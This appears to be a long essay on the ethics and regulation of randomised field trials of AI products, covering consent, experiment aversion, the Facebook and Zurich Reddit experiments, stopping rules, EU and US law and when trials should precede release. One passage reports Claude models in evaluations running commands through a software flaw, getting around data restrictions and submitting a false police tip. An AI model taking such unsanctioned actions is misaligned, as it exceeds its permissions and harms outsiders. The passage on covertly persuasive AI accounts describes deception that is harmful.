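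US rules let review boards waive consent if a study poses minimal risk, does not damage participants' rights or welfare, and could not practicably go ahead otherwise. Vogt, Heck and colleagues note in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials* that boards customarily waive consent for low-risk trials of everyday medical practice when asking everyone would make the results uninformative. Such trials can test things as mundane as the wording of prompts to staff and telephone scripts. According to *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale*, tests of both were among the ten randomised tests that the New York hospital system NYU Langone completed within a year.

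Ethicists also ask for equipoise, or genuine uncertainty about which arm of a trial is better. An individual doctor may prefer one arm, as long as the experts as a group are undecided. *Is equipoise a useful concept to justify randomised controlled trials* describes a survey of 75 clinicians in Pakistan that looked for this collective uncertainty before drawing conclusions about a trial of talking therapy for young people who self-harm. In *Study design factors influencing patients’ willingness to participate in clinical research*, patients were less willing to join a trial when its description stated that nobody knew which treatment was better, although this uncertainty is what makes the trial fair.

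Company product tests often fall outside these rules. The main US regulation, the Common Rule, covers research that federal agencies fund or conduct, and defines research as a systematic investigation meant to produce generalisable knowledge. A company that uses its own money to improve its chatbot can fall outside the rules on both counts, unless the product is a medical device under the FDA's authority. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that social media platforms don't ask users to consent to A/B tests and rarely disclose them, though the risk is usually minimal.

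Academics who work through a platform may also face little scrutiny. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads* reports an experiment with vaccination advertisements in six countries. The University of Texas at Austin's review board exempted it, and the researchers sought no consent, because Meta handled all the personal data and gave them only totals. Whether a study needs full review can therefore depend on who runs it and who sees the data, even if users experience the same thing.

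### Do people object to experiments or to what is in them?

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer thinks much of the unease about experiments is a mistake, which Meyer calls the "A/B illusion". People judge a comparison of two policies more harshly than either policy alone, even when nobody knows which is better. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from education software. The publisher Pearson randomly assigned schools so that their students saw one of two kinds of encouraging message, or none, while solving problems. Critics condemned the experiment, although nobody had complained when the software had no messages, and few people would have minded if every student had received them. The students without encouragement attempted more problems, so Pearson might have made its product worse if it had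 added the messages for everyone without testing them.

Meyer and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 people. Participants read about someone who adopts policy A for everyone, adopts policy B for everyone, or tests A against B at random. Each participant rated one of these decisions from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). In the first study, a hospital director wants to prevent infections by printing a safety checklist on doctors' badges or on posters. The badges scored 3.93 on average, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74. Healthcare workers reacted much as the public did. Of seven other areas, including genetic testing and retirement plans, all but basic income showed the same pattern, with an average gap of 0.44 SD.

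In the four experiments whose comments the researchers analysed, 18% of people who rated a test complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1% of those who rated a policy made this complaint, although the policy descriptions didn't mention consent either.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, found a flaw in Meyer's comparison. If 15% of people dislike giving teachers longer holidays and a different 15% dislike giving them bonuses, 30% will oppose a test that includes both, even if nobody minds experiments. A fair comparison is between the experiment and the policy each person likes less. Because Meyer's participants had rated only one decision each, Dietvorst and colleagues had to estimate the ratings of the less-liked policies. In seven of the nine scenarios, the aversion disappeared, with average ratings of 3.48 for the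 experiments and 3.44 for the less-liked policies. It remained in the two medical scenarios, which they thought had misleading descriptions. For instance, the hospital director in the test, but not in the policies, knows of two life-saving measures and withholds one for no stated reason.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, then asked 1,955 people to rate and rank all three decisions.

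| Scenario | Less-liked policy, average rating | Experiment, average rating | Ranked experiment best | Ranked experiment worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital checklist | 3.63 | 3.33 | 37% | 46% |
| Blood-pressure drugs | 3.86 | 3.47 | 59% | 37% |
| Genetic testing | 3.65 | 3.17 | 23% | 55% |
| Retirement plans | 3.77 | 3.36 | 34% | 49% |
| Self-driving cars | 3.31 | 3.62 | 42% | 31% |

In four of the five scenarios, people rated the experiment below even the policy they liked less. But they were divided, and a majority thought testing the blood-pressure drugs was the best option.

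Later work has not settled how general the aversion is. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* describes seven studies by Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis in 2023. The aversion appeared in their direct replication, but not in general across six versions with different wording, more countries and more ways to respond. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, object that the six versions changed many things at once and that some of their measures did show aversion. Vogt and colleagues surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 members of the public. Depending on the scenario, 28% to 57% of people rated a medical experiment below both of its treatments, and 6% to 35% rated it above both.

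People may also be more willing to choose an experiment than to judge it morally best. *Revealed preferences for policy experiments* (Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse, 2025) studied a German scheme that helps poor households replace old refrigerators. Only 39% of people picked a randomised test of two reminders as the morally best option. When other participants made a choice that could decide what happened to 200 households, 72% chose the test, as did 67% of policy-makers and practitioners. However, the reminders were harmless, and participants could later earn money by predicting the results, which gave them a selfish reason to want good data.

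Even a strong and general aversion to experiments would show only that people are inconsistent. They could become consistent by accepting more experiments or by demanding consent for untested policies too, and Meyer and colleagues concede that this demand is often reasonable.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Meyer's argument applies to trials comparing two policies that would each be acceptable for everyone. Many AI trials instead compare a new product with no product, and it is uncertain whether the product would be acceptable for everyone. Testing a therapy chatbot that might worsen depression is riskier than testing two wordings of a message. Researchers can still justify the chatbot trial, but they need volunteers, supervision and a realistic prospect of benefit. They cannot justify it by saying the company might have imposed the chatbot on everybody.

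The argument is also weaker when people can't leave. An adult who dislikes a website's new design can go elsewhere, but a pupil can't easily change schools. In a lecture on the same research, Meyer (2019) concludes instead that hospitals, schools and other organisations with captive audiences often have a duty to experiment, because they will impose some policy anyway and ought to know its effects. That is a good reason for a school to compare two tutors it would be willing to use, but the school should still offer pupils another way to do the homework.

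A company that already suspects harm has a weaker case for running a trial. If its own data suggest that a new feature makes users dependent, the public may accept the feature only because the company has withheld the data. Equipoise depends on everything the organisers know, so the company should repair or drop the feature rather than try it on more people. If millions of people already have it, the company can randomise who loses it first.

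### Facebook's news feed and Zurich's Reddit accounts

For one week in 2012, Facebook altered what some users saw from their friends. Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* puts the number of users at 700,000. Facebook left out some positive posts for one group and some negative posts for another. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported in 2014 that people who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly fewer positive words. The differences were no larger than 0.02 standard deviations.

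Many users were angry that Facebook had tried to influence their moods without telling them. The researchers had treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, had decided that its board did not need to review the study, because Facebook ran the experiment and Hancock saw only the results. The journal later printed an expression of concern that users had been unable to give informed consent or opt out, though it acknowledged that the Common Rule did not bind a private company. Kramer apologised for the anxiety the paper had caused.

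Defenders, including Meyer, replied that Facebook's software already chose which posts people saw every day without their consent, and that outrage would drive companies to experiment in secret. It was also uncertain whether the change would hurt or help users. Kramer said that one motive was the common worry that friends' cheerful posts make people feel left out. If they do, showing fewer of them would have helped. This uncertainty makes the experiment easier to defend than its critics allowed, but it doesn't justify Facebook's failure to tell the participants afterwards, which it could have done once the week was over without affecting the results.

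The University of Zurich's experiment is harder to defend. Between November 2024 and March 2025, its researchers posted AI-generated comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posed as humans, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black opponent of the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, the researchers used a second model to infer the user's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts. A draft paper reported that the AI comments changed minds three to six times as often as human ones.

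The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and complained to the university. They said members had not come to the forum to be experimented on. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment morally and legally wrong. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it, that asking for consent would have ruined the test, and that a person had checked every comment. The university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It also said at first that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The researchers then decided not to publish.

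People who object to this experiment are being consistent, not falling for the A/B illusion, because hardly anyone would accept AI accounts posing as rape victims on every forum. The deception was also avoidable. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with copies of the forum's discussions, without posting there, and Velez and colleagues later tested covert persuasion on people who at least knew they were using a chatbot.

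### Classes, children and people who wait

Individual consent is difficult when researchers randomise whole classes. A pupil can refuse to open an AI tutor but can't avoid lessons planned around it. Researchers therefore ask the school for permission and let families decline optional parts, such as surveys or the use of chat records. The Ottawa Statement, a 2012 guideline for such trials, says that a school or hospital cannot consent on behalf of the people in it.

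Requiring a signed form from every family can hide a harm. Suppose that 60% of families return the form and their children gain 0.10 SD from the tutor, while the other 40% of pupils would lose 0.20 SD. A trial of the first group finds a gain of 0.10 SD, but the average effect on the whole school would be

0.6 × 0.10 − 0.4 × 0.20 = −0.02 SD.

If the risk is low, researchers can avoid this by analysing anonymous grades for everyone whose family has not opted out.

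Researchers can also randomize people first and then seek consent only from those offered the new treatment. *Ethical Acceptability of Postrandomization Consent in Pragmatic Clinical Trials* found that the public generally approved of this, but its examples involved a common food supplement, and people may object more when the treatment is a therapy chatbot.

For research with children, US rules generally require permission from a parent and agreement from any child old enough to give it. The rules exempt comparisons of ordinary teaching methods in ordinary schools if the research is unlikely to harm pupils' opportunity to learn the required material. A trial of an AI tutor that gives hints could plausibly qualify. The Turkish results would make it hard to claim the exemption for a chatbot that gives full solutions. EU law has its own consent requirements.

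The comparison group raises the opposite worry. Collins, in *Are randomised controlled trials ethical?*, asks whether it is right to withhold something that might help. If experts are uncertain whether it helps, the people who wait may be better off, as the Maryland students without the assistant perhaps were. A lottery is also fairer than giving a scarce product to the schools that ask first. Neither argument justifies withholding a product once its benefit is clear, and a promise of later access does little for a pupil in the final year.

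Researchers also owe a useful result to people who accept a risk or a delay. Wilder and Zhou argue that because field experiments affect participants directly, researchers are obliged to design them so that society learns as much as possible. Researchers who run a trial too small to detect the harm it was meant to look for fail that obligation, even if every participant signed a consent form.

### When to stop a trial

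Stopping rules limit the harm to participants. In large medical trials, an independent committee examines each group's results during the trial and can recommend stopping it. Technology companies can react faster. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* explains that they check product tests almost in real time, because a fault could hurt many users. The companies would need to watch for distress or falling grades as closely as for software faults.

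For serious incidents, a simple count may be enough. Suppose that two in 1,000 people with depression normally need emergency care during a three-month period, and that 1,000 patients receive a therapy chatbot. The organisers agree to pause the trial at the sixth case. If λ is the expected number of cases, the probability of a pause is approximately

1 − Σ e^−λ λ^k/k!, summed over k from 0 to 5.

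With a harmless chatbot, λ is 2 and the probability of a false alarm is 1.7%. If the chatbot quadruples the risk, λ is 8 and the probability of a pause is 81%. If it only doubles the risk, the probability is 21%, so the rule is likely to catch a large increase in risk but miss a moderate one. Checking the count every day does not add false alarms the way repeated significance tests do, because the number of cases can only rise.

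Stopping a trial early because the product seems to work calls for more caution than pausing it over possible harm. In the Turkish trial, a committee that watched only practice scores might have thought it unfair to withhold the chatbot that lowered exam scores. Organisers should stop a trial because of benefits only if the evidence is very strong and concerns the outcome that matters, but weaker evidence of serious harm is enough to justify a pause.

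### People outside the experiment

Participants' consent does not cover everyone a test can affect. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

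One of the incidents occurred on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model had been assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). A filter treated the tip as spam before any detective saw it (Police1, *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case*, 2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable" and said that such cases involve real victims and grieving families.

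Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal. It notified the agencies, briefed the White House and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the problem also occurred in a British government test, where a Claude model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

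None of the outsiders involved had agreed to take part, and a review board that looks only at a study's participants would have found nobody to protect. Testers can use copies of websites, or require a person to approve anything the model tries to send. Both make a test less realistic, so it may miss what the model would do on the open internet. That loss is justified before release, when the testers don't yet know what the model will do. In a later field trial, the organisers should count harm to outsiders in their stopping rules and tell anyone affected within days.

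### Terms that each side could accept

Someone who objects to using people for research could accept a trial of an AI tutor if the organisers had good reason to think the tutor might help, shared any evidence of harm with an independent board, and told families about the trial beforehand. Pupils would need an equally good way to do their work without the tutor. For a riskier product, such as a therapy chatbot, each patient would have to consent and be able to leave without losing other care. The objector would probably also want the company to compensate anyone who was injured.

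Someone who thinks releasing a product untested is worse than running a trial would accept these terms if the trial could still produce a usable result. Review of a low-risk comparison would have to take only weeks, and boards would have to allow notice with an opt-out where individual consent would distort the results. This person would also want a company that plans to release a product without a trial to answer the same questions: what it knows about possible harm, whether users can refuse, and who can stop the release.

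Objectors to field trials and their defenders would still disagree about moderate risks that participants can't avoid, such as those from an AI tutor built into every lesson. An objector might insist on volunteer classes, even though volunteers may not be typical. A defender might accept random assignment of all classes, provided the school would otherwise have bought the tutor for everyone.

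## When a trial should come before wide release

European Union law allows developers to test high-risk AI systems on real people before sale but does not require it. California and New York regulate the largest developers but do not require them to assess how their products affect ordinary users. Medical-device law comes closest to what advocates of staged trials want, but it applies only to products with a medical purpose.

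### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on developers of "high-risk" systems, such as AI that decides who gets into a school or helps set pupils' grades. *Article 9*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires developers to test these systems against preset measures and thresholds before selling them. The tests "may include" real-world conditions, so a developer can comply with laboratory tests alone.

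Developers who want to go further must meet the conditions in *Article 60*, which the website artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces. They must send a plan to a national authority, which has 30 days to answer. In countries that allow tacit approval, the test may go ahead if the authority doesn't answer in time. The test may last six months, with an extension of up to six more. Developers must protect participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability, report serious incidents, be able to recall the system, and ensure that its decisions can be reversed or disregarded. They are liable for any damage. *Article 61*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires participants to consent before the test, after learning its purpose, its length and their right to leave without giving a reason.

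These rules protect participants well, but a test that meets them may reveal little about effects on users. Under the Act, the purpose of a test is to gather reliable data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The test does not need a comparison group or an outcome such as exam results. The reversal condition suits a system that proposes grades, because a teacher can overrule it, but nobody can reverse a term in which pupils copied their homework. Six months is also short for testing a tutor, because the fall in exam scores that Strömberg and colleagues found took about that long to reach its full size.

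A developer can also test inside a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which an authority supervises work on a new system for a limited time. Every member state must have access to at least one by 2 August 2027. The Commission adopted detailed rules for sandboxes in November 2026. According to their preamble, reproduced in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), leaving a sandbox does not count as approval to sell the system. Authorities should still take a sandbox report into account favourably and speed up later checks. A sandbox can therefore provide advice and perhaps evidence, but a system does not have to go through one.

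The European Union's duty to test was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duty will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as education and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The permission to test in real-world conditions still took effect in August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the Omnibus extended it to many of those regulated products. *Article 60a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets member states allow similar tests of further products, which now include machinery.

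The delay also gives developers a reason to release early. A developer that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the new date can keep selling the same model, and doesn't have to meet the new duties unless it changes the design significantly. A company that spends the autumn of 2027 on a careful trial could miss that exemption, while a competitor that skips the trial gets it.

The Act's categories are also poorly suited to covering harm to learning. In its examples, the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* classifies a learning assistant as high-risk if teachers use its reports to decide grades. A language app that pupils choose for themselves is not high-risk, and neither is a learning companion for pupils with dyslexia that only informs teaching. The classification depends on whether the system is used to judge pupils, not on whether it reduces their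 learning. GPT Base, the chatbot that lowered exam scores in Turkey, answered students' questions but did not grade them, so it probably would not count as high-risk.

Medical law requires more evidence before release. The EU's Medical Device Regulation makes manufacturers justify their clinical evidence before sale, and for implants and the highest-risk devices it requires clinical investigations in people, with some exceptions. Software can fall into the highest class if a wrong output could lead to death. In the United States, many devices reach the market because they resemble an existing one, often without a new trial, but the stricter routes can require clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. Neither system always requires random assignment. Whether either system applies also depends on the purpose the manufacturer claims, so a general chatbot may not be covered even if many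 people consult it about their health.

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires developers to run a trial of a model's effects on users, such as a comparison with non-users. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish how they assess "catastrophic risk", and to publish a summary of their assessments when they release a new model. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. That definition would not cover a chatbot that made a million pupils worse at algebra. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires published safety frameworks and reports of critical incidents.

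### Pausing AI in New York and Los Angeles

Schools can restrict AI without waiting for legislators. In September 2026, New York City barred pupils through eighth grade from using generative AI for one school year, which affects nearly 600,000 children (News 12, *New York City schools ban student use of generative AI*, 2026). High schools could still make limited use of it, and the plan exempted assistive technology for pupils with disabilities and those learning English (Gould, *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*, 2026). In Los Angeles, software now blocks generative AI on pupils' school laptops and tablets. The decision to block it surprised the school board (Dale, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, 2026). The district's custom AI platform, Ed, which launched in March 2024, had already failed (Blume, *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*, 2026).

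A year's pause prevents possible harm and benefit, but on its own it provides hardly any evidence. All of New York's middle schools have the same rule, so their test scores in 2027 won't show what the rule did. Comparing eighth-graders with ninth-graders would mix the policy's effects with those of a year's difference in age and, for most pupils, a change of school. Pupils can also still use AI at home, as Ross (2026) points out in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean*.

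According to *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026), the New York and Los Angeles districts also banned ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23, but by the following August New York's chancellor had embraced it and Los Angeles was considering looser rules. If the new moratoriums end the same way, the districts will know little more about how AI affects learning than they do now.

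New York could avoid this by ending its pause with a lottery. If 200 middle schools wanted an AI tutor, the city could draw 100 to start in September 2027 and let the others start a year later. Assuming 300 pupils per school, with 15% of the variation in scores lying between schools and earlier scores explaining 80% of that part, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations. Because the city has already stopped AI use in these grades, it wouldn't have to take a tutor away from anyone to create the comparison group. It could start sooner in high schools by choosing the schools for its AI pilots by lottery.

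### Eight months of unnoticed harm

A trial delays a product's benefits to future users, but releasing the product untested exposes them to whatever harm it does before someone notices and stops it. Waiting is better when the harm a trial would prevent outweighs the benefit users would lose in the meantime.

Suppose people would use a tool for 36 months and there is a 20% chance that it is harmful. A good tool gives 1 unit of benefit a month and a bad one does 3 units of harm. If a six-month trial always gives the right answer, nobody releases the bad tool and people use the good one for the remaining 30 months. The expected result is

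0.8 × 30 × 1 = 24 units.

If the developer releases the tool immediately, a good tool gives 36 months of benefit and a bad one does harm for T months, until someone finds the harm and stops it. The expected result is

0.8 × 36 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 × T = 28.8 − 0.6T.

The two are equal when T is 8, so the trial is better if the harm would otherwise continue for more than eight months. In general, let p be the chance that the tool is harmful, b its monthly benefit if good, h its monthly harm if bad and d the length of the trial in months. The trial is better if

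T > (1 − p)bd/(ph).

The 36 months only set an upper limit on T. They do not appear in this formula, because a good tool gives the same benefit after the sixth month under either policy. If a developer replaces its model every six months and a trial's result doesn't carry over to the next version, the harm from any one version can't last eight months, so a six-month trial isn't worth the wait.

| Change to the assumptions | The trial is better if harm would last longer than |
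|---|---|
| None | 8 months |
| The chance of harm is 10% | 18 months |
| The chance of harm is 5% | 38 months, so never in this example |
| A bad tool does 10 units of harm a month | 2.4 months |
| The trial takes 12 months | 16 months |
| The trial catches 80% of bad tools and wrongly blocks 5% of good ones | 12.5 months |
| The trial catches only 40% of bad tools and wrongly blocks 5% of good ones | 25 months |
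| Each month of harm does as much damage again after the tool is withdrawn | 4 months |
| Half of all users get the tool during the trial, by lottery | 7 months |

The two rows on trial errors assume that a harm the trial missed would last as long after release as it would have without a trial. They show why a legal duty to run "a trial" would be a poor rule unless it also set a minimum size, because a weak trial delays good tools by the same six months and fails to catch most of the bad ones.

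The lottery row includes the effects on participants, which the basic calculation ignores. Before the trial, a month's use of this tool is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 units on average, so it makes sense to let many people take part. If a bad tool did 5 units of harm a month, the average would be −0.2, and the organisers should run the smallest trial that would still give a clear answer.

The 20% chance of harm is the least reliable number in the calculation. A company might put it at 5%, which gives a threshold of 38 months, while a critic might put it at 40%, which gives three months. The trials that have found harm don't show how likely it is in the average product, because researchers tend to test products they are worried about. People can more easily agree on how long a harm would last, since that depends on who would notice it and from what records. OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering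 update to GPT-4o within about four days. With the numbers above, the loss from four days of harm is less than 0.1 units on average, compared with 4.8 from a six-month wait. But a school that judges an AI tutor by homework scores might not notice a loss of learning for years.

The calculation also adds up benefits and harms regardless of who gets them, so a tool that helps nine people slightly and hurts the tenth badly could pass. Anyone who finds that unacceptable can weight harm more heavily, which shortens the time that makes a trial worthwhile.

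### What a regulator should ask

The calculation suggests five questions about a product. How serious is the worst likely harm compared with the benefit? Does the harm last after people stop using the product? How soon after release would someone notice the harm? Can users refuse the product or stop using it, and are they especially vulnerable? Could a trial of practical size detect the harm?

Whether users can leave matters partly because it affects how long harm lasts. An adult who finds that an app makes things worse can delete it, which ends the harm to them even if the company never finds out, but a pupil whose teacher assigns homework in the app has to keep using it. Someone who has become dependent on a chatbot may not want to stop using it, or may not see it as the cause of the harm.

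A trial should come before wide release when the likely harm is serious or lasting, would probably continue for longer than the calculation allows, and is common enough for the trial to find. If the harm would show up in the company's logs within days, gradual release is better. If it affects one user in a million, a trial will miss it, and the developer should look for it with red-teaming before release and monitoring afterwards. In every case, developers should start with the quicker stages, so they don't wait a year to learn what a laboratory study could show in a week.

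| Product | How long a harm could go unnoticed | Can users leave? | What a trial could detect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School tutor | Years, if homework scores rise | Hardly, if lessons depend on it | A moderate loss of learning | Trial before a whole district adopts it |
| Medical adviser for the public | Years, because patients may not connect an illness with bad advice | Yes, but some have no doctor | Delayed care and needless hospital visits, but not rare deaths | Trial before sale |
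| Companion chatbot | Months or years | Dependent users may not want to | Loneliness and dependence, but not rare psychiatric crises | Trial before sale to minors or as help for lonely or ill people |
| Coding assistant | Days for many faults, longer for lost skills | Usually, though an employer may insist | Changes in speed and quality | No trial before release |

### A school tutor

A district should not build an AI tutor into lessons in all its schools until a trial lasting most of a school year has compared the unaided exam results of pupils with and without the tutor. Pupils can't easily avoid the tutor, and the most visible measure of their work may improve while they learn less. The trial should be large enough to rule out a loss that parents would care about. If the tutor has no effect, ruling out a loss of 0.10 SD takes about 290 classes of 25 pupils in each group, or fewer if researchers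 adjust for earlier scores. A trial of that size is too large for most single schools but feasible for a large district or a company with many customers.

The best objection to delaying release for a trial is that pupils already use ChatGPT at home. If the school's tutor withholds full solutions and draws pupils away from a chatbot that gives them, delaying the tutor prolongs the more harmful habit. In the calculation, a tutor that did 2 units of good a month instead of 1 would need a trial only if its harm would last more than 16 months.

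This is a good reason to compare the tutor with whatever pupils use now, and to choose half of the schools by lottery to start at once. It is a weaker reason to skip the trial, because it depends on pupils switching to the tutor, and most of Maryland's students ignored the assistant they were offered.

### A medical adviser

When a chatbot is sold to the public to tell them whether they need a doctor, bad advice can do permanent damage, and a patient who waits too long may never learn that different advice would have helped. The developer should first run a laboratory study like that of Bean and colleagues, which put no patients at risk. If the chatbot passes, a randomised trial should compare its users with people who use their ordinary sources of advice, and measure how quickly the seriously ill get care and how many healthy people go to hospital unnecessarily.

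But a trial may delay a real benefit and still be inconclusive. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult could not establish whether the tool reduced treatment failures. Its best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. If that is right, a health service that sees 100,000 patients a month would have 3,000 avoidable failures during a six-month wait.

The objection is strong for a tool like AI Consult. A trained clinician can overrule the tool, reviewers linked no deaths to it, and a health service could immediately give it to half of its clinics, chosen by lottery. The objection is much weaker for a chatbot that advises patients directly, because nobody checks its answers before patients act on them. People without a doctor have the most to gain from such a chatbot but are also the least likely to get a second opinion, so the trial should include them.

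### A companion chatbot

Companies should test AI companions in a trial before selling them to minors or advertising them as help for people who are lonely or ill. These users may be easier to hurt, and a company that tracks ratings and return visits could mistake dependence for satisfaction. The trial should enroll adults before teenagers. For companions sold to other adults, the company could instead release each major new feature to everyone except a random group of users, then compare the two groups' loneliness and contact with other people after a few months.

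The strongest argument against the trial is that it would clear products that deserve suspicion. Kirk and colleagues found no average effect of warm chatbots on emotional health, and the harms that worry people most, such as suicide and psychosis, are too rare to measure in a trial of a few thousand users. A company could then advertise its companion as clinically tested.

The objection holds for rare crises, and a regulator should forbid any such claim about them. Conversations with simulated users in distress are a better test of how a companion responds in a crisis, and no one gets hurt. But dependence is common enough to study in a trial, and one longer than Kirk's four weeks could show whether people with possible signs of dependence later see less of their friends.

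### A coding assistant

A developer can release an ordinary coding assistant without a field trial. Its users are mostly adults at work, their employers can stop paying for it, and many of its mistakes make a test fail or leave a record. The models also change so fast that the result of a six-month trial may soon be out of date, as METR's first result was.

Some of its harms are less visible, however. Programmers may lose skills or overload the colleagues who review their code, and a security flaw may go unnoticed for years.

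These are good reasons for employers to measure the effects, but not for the developer to delay wide release. A large employer can introduce the assistant in one randomly chosen division at a time and track defects, review times and what junior staff can do without it. The developer should wait, however, if an agent can alter hospital software or a power station's controls without a person's approval. Its first mistake could be serious, so it should work first on copies of the systems and then on the real ones under close supervision.

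### Who should pay for trials, run them and publish the results

The developer should pay for the trial, because it profits from the product and would otherwise leave others to bear the consequences of its mistakes. But it should not choose the researchers or analyse the data. Developers could pay a fee to a public body, which appoints an independent team and agrees the main outcome, the size of the trial and the stopping rules before anyone sees a result. Developers would owe the fee whatever the trial finds.

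A fixed fee could keep small companies out of the market. In the EU's sandboxes, small firms normally take part free of charge, and authorities may charge others no more than the actual cost. Public money could likewise cover most of a trial's cost for small developers and nonprofits. Several small firms with similar tutors could also share a trial and its comparison group, if each tutor has enough pupils for a separate result.

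The institutions that would use the product have to help run the trial. Districts and health services have the exam results and medical records, and only they can randomly choose which of their schools or clinics get the product. They should agree to take part before they sign a contract covering all their schools or clinics, while they can still refuse the product. Under Article 60, the developer and the organisation using the system oversee the test themselves. That may be adequate for checking whether software works, but a trial that decides whether a product can go on sale needs an outside team and a safety board that can stop the trial.

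The public body should publish the plan before the trial starts and the results within a fixed period after it ends, such as six months, even if the company has withdrawn the product. Article 60 requires developers to send the final outcomes to the national authority but does not require anyone to publish them. A school in another country could then buy a tutor without learning that it had already failed a trial. The published results should identify the exact version of the model and its instructions, and report the size of the effect, what the comparison group used, how many people used the product, and the results for any vulnerable groups named in the plan. Companies can keep their code and participants' conversations private.
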